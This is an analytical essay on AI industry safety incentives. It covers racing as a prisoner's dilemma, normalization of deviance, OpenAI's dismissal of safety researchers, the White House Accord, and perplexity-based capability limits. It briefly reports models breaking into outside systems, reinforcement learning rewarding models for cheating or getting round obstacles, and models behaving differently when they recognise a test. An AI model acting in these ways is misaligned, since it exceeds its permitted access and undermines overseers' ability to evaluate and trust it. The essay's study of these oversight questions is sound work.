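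| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A is fast | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two companies, A and B, can each be careful or fast. If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by being fast. If B is fast, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by being fast. A does better by being fast in both cases, and so does B, so each ends up with 1, although each would get 3 if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The companies might still race even if every employee of both sincerely wanted both to be careful.

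Now suppose an auditor imposes a penalty of 2 on any company that chooses to be fast:

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A is fast | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

Being careful now earns 3 instead of 2 against a careful rival, and 0 instead of −1 against a fast one. Each company does better by being careful whatever the other does, so neither has to trust the other.

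Any penalty above 1 would be enough if the auditor always caught fast companies. If the auditor sometimes misses them, the penalty times the chance of being caught has to exceed 1. A penalty of 2 then works only if the auditor catches more than half the offenders, while a penalty of 10 works if it catches more than a tenth.

The penalty also has to apply to both companies. If only A faces it, A still chooses to be careful, but B goes fast, so A gets 0 and B gets 4. A would have got 1 with no auditor, so a careful company has good reason to resist a rule that its rivals can ignore.

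Real companies face this choice again with each new model, which can sustain careful work without an auditor. Suppose each company stays careful until the other goes fast, and goes fast forever after that. If *δ* is the chance that there will be another round, staying careful is at least as good as going fast when:

3 / (1 − *δ*) ≥ 4 + *δ* / (1 − *δ*)

This is true when *δ* is at least one third, each company can see what the other did, and neither believes that the next model will settle the contest. Someone who expects AI to take over AI research soon may believe that it will.

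The model's payoffs cover only the two companies, though an accident can also hurt people outside them. The model also leaves out degrees of care, auditors' mistakes, and differences there may be between what a company's staff and investors want. Going fast may be less profitable than the first table assumes, because companies lose time and customers when accidents happen. If those losses came to more than 1, the dilemma would disappear even without an auditor. Nobody has measured the real payoffs, so the game shows how a popular norm can fail but can't be used to estimate how often norms fail.

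### Whether safety research can favour reckless companies

Some advocates of AI regulation argue that better safety methods could make matters worse if companies are free to ignore them. The argument has four premises:

1. Companies with more capable models improve them faster than companies with less capable ones.
2. Companies with higher safety standards develop capability more slowly.
3. Reckless companies are more likely to cause a catastrophe than cautious ones.
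4. Without regulation, cautious companies adopt more new safety methods than reckless ones do.

If all four are true, each new method slows the cautious companies a little more, which widens the gap and makes a reckless company more likely to end up with the most capable models.

A company with more capable models can extend its lead, because those models attract investment and help it do research. But rivals can catch up by using published ideas or distilling the leader's models. The leading companies have so far stayed close in capability despite their different attitudes to safety.

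The second premise is true of many precautions. Monitoring uses computation, and a failed test can mean retraining a model. But accidents also slow companies down (OpenAI paused research after the Hugging Face attack), and some safety methods improve the product, as RLHF did. A precaution puts a company at a disadvantage only if the company loses more by taking it than by skipping it. That is probably common, since outsiders bear much of the harm.

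Whether the third premise is true depends on what "reckless" means. If it means "likely to cause harm", the premise is true by definition. But the argument works only if it means "using fewer safety methods", and a company can use many such methods and still be dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic both do a lot of safety research, and models from both broke into outside systems.

Companies sometimes adopt safety methods voluntarily, which counts against the fourth premise. They may do so because customers demand a method or because a free tool makes it cheap. These incentives work poorly for expensive precautions that customers never see, such as monitoring a model during training, so the premise is most plausible for such precautions.

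Even with all four premises, the overall danger might not increase. Suppose a cautious and a reckless company are equally likely to lead, and the chance of catastrophe is 10% if the cautious one leads and 20% if the reckless one does. The overall chance is 15%. A new safety method then halves the danger from the cautious company to 5%, but slows it down so that its chance of leading falls to *q*. The overall chance of catastrophe, in per cent, becomes:

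5*q* + 20(1 − *q*)

This is below 15 as long as *q* is above one third. The method would do more harm than good only if it removed more than a third of the cautious company's chance of leading.

People who make this argument usually want more money for policy work, if necessary at the expense of research. They are right that a standard that applied to every company would remove the disadvantage, but regulators can only require methods that somebody has developed.

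### How carelessness comes to seem normal

In the game, a company knows whether it is being careful, but Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that organisations can become careless without anyone choosing to. They take the idea from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven astronauts.

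The evening before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol argued against the launch. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared that the O-rings sealing the joints of the booster rockets could fail. Engineers had openly recorded O-ring erosion on earlier flights, but each safe return made it look more acceptable. The launch had also been delayed several times. NASA had once expected people to show that a launch was safe, but by then anyone who wanted to stop one had to show that it was unsafe.

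Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. A practice breaks a safety norm, nothing terrible happens, and people gradually come to see it as normal. On this account, the managers were competent people who sincerely believed the launch was safe. The threat of a penalty does little to deter people who think they are already being careful, although an outside inspection might show them that they aren't.

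Barkett and colleagues describe four mechanisms behind this drift. They illustrate them with *Challenger*, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, and argue that all four are at work in AI companies:

| Mechanism | Example from the past | Claim about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | NASA's delays made caution harder to defend | Competition between companies and countries makes safety work look like an obstacle |
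| False assurance from past success | Each flight that survived O-ring erosion made the next easier to approve | Companies treat good test results and uneventful releases as proof of safety |
| Structural secrecy, in which the division of labour keeps information from those who need it | Operators at Three Mile Island dealt with small faults informally, so warnings did not reach people who could act | Safety teams' concerns may not reach those who decide on releases |
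| Weakened independent oversight | Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee | Companies write, apply and enforce their own safety policies |

The claim about oversight has the best support. OpenAI's leaders, for example, can overrule the group that advises them on safeguards. But "weakened" is the wrong word, because the aviation regulator gave up work it had the power to do, while American AI companies have never had a comparable regulator. The comparison is a good argument for creating independent oversight, but it doesn't show that AI companies have moved away from it.

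Competition between AI companies is intense. Barkett and colleagues argue that it has shifted the burden of proof as happened at NASA, but they cite general works about AI races rather than records of actual decisions. OpenAI's response to the June alert before the Hugging Face attack is better evidence of such a shift, because the evaluation kept running by default. OpenAI's new rules make pausing the default after serious alerts.

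The absence of disaster is some evidence of safety, although Barkett and colleagues call it logically invalid to treat it that way. If each release had a 10% chance of causing a disaster, 20 in a row would pass safely only about 12% of the time, so 20 safe releases are real evidence against a danger that large. They are only weak evidence against smaller dangers, since 20 safe releases would happen 82% of the time if the chance were 1% and 98% if it were 0.1%. The inference also assumes that the next release resembles the earlier ones. A rocket launch in freezing weather did not resemble most earlier launches, and a much more capable model may not resemble its predecessors either.

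The evidence for structural secrecy is the weakest. Barkett and colleagues point to safety researchers who resigned and said their companies put products first. That complaint is about priorities, and leaders can have the wrong priorities even when they have all the relevant information.

All three historical cases ended in disaster, so they can't show how often the mechanisms lead to one. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this, and cite a review of 33 studies that found similar dynamics in every industry it covered, from oil to healthcare. If the mechanisms are that common, many organisations must have them for years without a catastrophe. Finding them in an AI company is therefore a reason to look closer, but isn't enough to predict a disaster.

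The paper acknowledges that its evidence would also fit companies that are learning under difficult conditions. To distinguish learning from normalization, it suggests comparing successive versions of each company's safety policy with a timeline of events. Rules that mostly loosen after a rival's release would point to normalization, while rules that change in response to new safety information would point to learning. The stricter rules at OpenAI and Anthropic after the 2026 incidents look like learning, but companies often tighten rules right after an accident, so a more revealing test is whether the rules survive a year of competition.

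### The dismissals at OpenAI

In all three historical cases, people inside the organisation objected and their superiors overruled them. Barkett and colleagues therefore want companies to record safety objections, answer them in writing, and send them to someone outside the chain of command. These steps only work if employees think they can object without losing their jobs.

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) reports both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it did not describe what they had done.

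The researchers gave a different account, partly in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him further details. According to the letter, Balesni worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

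The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company that gives outsiders deep access needs rules about what staff may share, and the researchers could have broken those rules with good intentions. OpenAI also invited METR in, which counts against the idea that it wanted to hide everything. But an accusation this vague is hard to check. The researchers also had a personal interest in telling their side.

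The effect of the dismissals on norms depends less on the true reason for them than on what colleagues believe the reason was. The three researchers feared that the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement. If other employees conclude that speaking frankly to an evaluator can get them fired, the company has in effect penalized being careful. Employees who don't know exactly which rule the three broke can't be sure of avoiding it, so they may say less to evaluators about everything. OpenAI could reduce that risk without revealing secrets by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell evaluators and by letting someone independent review dismissals that involve contact with evaluators.

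### The White House Accord

Ten days before OpenAI announced the dismissals, six companies had promised to let outsiders check their safety work. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, list them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence uses the Trump administration's name for AI in general, and it has four layers, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

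1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether it gets into technical systems in unintended ways
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
4. An independent committee of the company's board that hears from everyone involved and makes sure the company fixes any problems

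The controls cover training, so the Accord would apply to tests like the ones that went wrong in 2026. The board committee also lets safety staff bypass managers who are under pressure to release a product, much as Barkett and colleagues recommend.

The Accord originally had no dates. After a meeting on December 3, the White House said the companies would form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a plan for their controls by December 31. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that minimum standards are due by January 31, 2027, and that the companies "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the same day. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

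Six companies making the same promise is better than one making it alone, because keeping it puts none of them behind the other five. But the Accord doesn't cover companies that didn't sign, including those in China, and it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) summarizes the terms similarly in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

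In the game's terms, the Accord provides an auditor but no fixed penalty. A bad report could still embarrass a company or alarm its board, which might be enough to make some companies keep their promises. But the auditors report to the board of the company that hired them. Unless somebody publishes the findings, rivals can't tell whether a company kept its promise, so they can't respond to a breach as they would in the repeated game. Boeing's case also shows the risk of relying on checkers who are close to the company they check. Barkett and colleagues would prefer evaluators whose funding and access don't depend on the developer.

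### Agreed limits on capability

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed a more ambitious agreement on November 30 in *People must remain in control of the future*. They praise competition for driving progress and preventing concentrations of power, but also call for limits on how far AI can exceed people's abilities. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. OpenAI argues that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind, and says its own September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

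The proposal relies on a measure called perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward eight days earlier. It shows how well a model predicts text after pre-training. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. Researchers often report its logarithm, called loss:

Perplexity = *e*^loss

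An agreement might forbid companies to go below a certain loss until they could monitor their models well enough. Lower loss and perplexity mean better predictions. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's internal code (a perplexity of about 2.7), and models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76 (a perplexity of about 2.1).

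Perplexity has some advantages over a limit on computation. It falls when a company finds a more efficient way to pre-train, so it would reflect algorithmic progress that a compute limit misses. Developers can also measure it before a model has finished training.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool and offers to work on shared measures, but sees serious drawbacks in using it as a limit. Each company measures loss on its own code, so a loss of 0.8 at one company isn't comparable to 0.8 at another. A company could also stay within a limit by testing its model on code that is harder to predict. A common test set would help if companies could keep it out of their training data.

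Kaplan's other main objection, which is harder to fix, is that loss measures only the result of pre-training, and reinforcement learning afterwards can add a great deal of capability. The Rupture Brief reports Kaplan's comparison of two OpenAI models with a loss of about 0.904. GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's capability index, while o1 scores 142.5. If companies limited only pre-training, they would probably do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns may be more dangerous. The warning is plausible because reinforcement learning can reward a model for cheating or getting round obstacles.

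Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among models with public weights, capability at a given perplexity rose 52% as fast as capability at the frontier of such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading companies' private models, which Ivanov is unsure about, a year's normal progress would take about 1.9 years under a limit. Ivanov treats this as the most a limit could slow progress, since companies that couldn't improve pre-training would put more effort into everything else. The delay could still be valuable if safety researchers used it well, but a limit on perplexity alone would not stop capability from rising.

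A better measure would have to include what a model can do after all of its training. Measuring that requires benchmarks, but companies can train for them, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Combining loss with several capability tests would make evasion harder, because a company would have to keep its measured loss high and its test scores low.

An exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic is modest evidence that rivals can cooperate. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that publishing OpenAI's loss figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. Twelve days later, Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and said he was responding in kind. Cooperation in a repeated game starts this way, with one side accepting a small disadvantage and the other matching it. But a company gives up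 far less by publishing a graph than by holding back a model, and a limit would hurt the leading company most, because its rivals could keep improving until they reached it.

Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. Anthropic has a partial answer on who would check compliance. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it says it plans to bring in independent evaluators from several organisations and give them about as much access as its internal risk teams have. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and track how much of the company's AI research is done by AI systems.

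Evaluators with that much access could probably tell whether a company had crossed a limit, if its staff felt free to talk to them. But Anthropic could presumably end the arrangement, and the evaluators could not make a company stop. Companies could agree on a penalty among themselves. For example, each could pay a large deposit and lose it if the evaluators found a breach. Otherwise, governments would have to impose the penalty through a law or a treaty.
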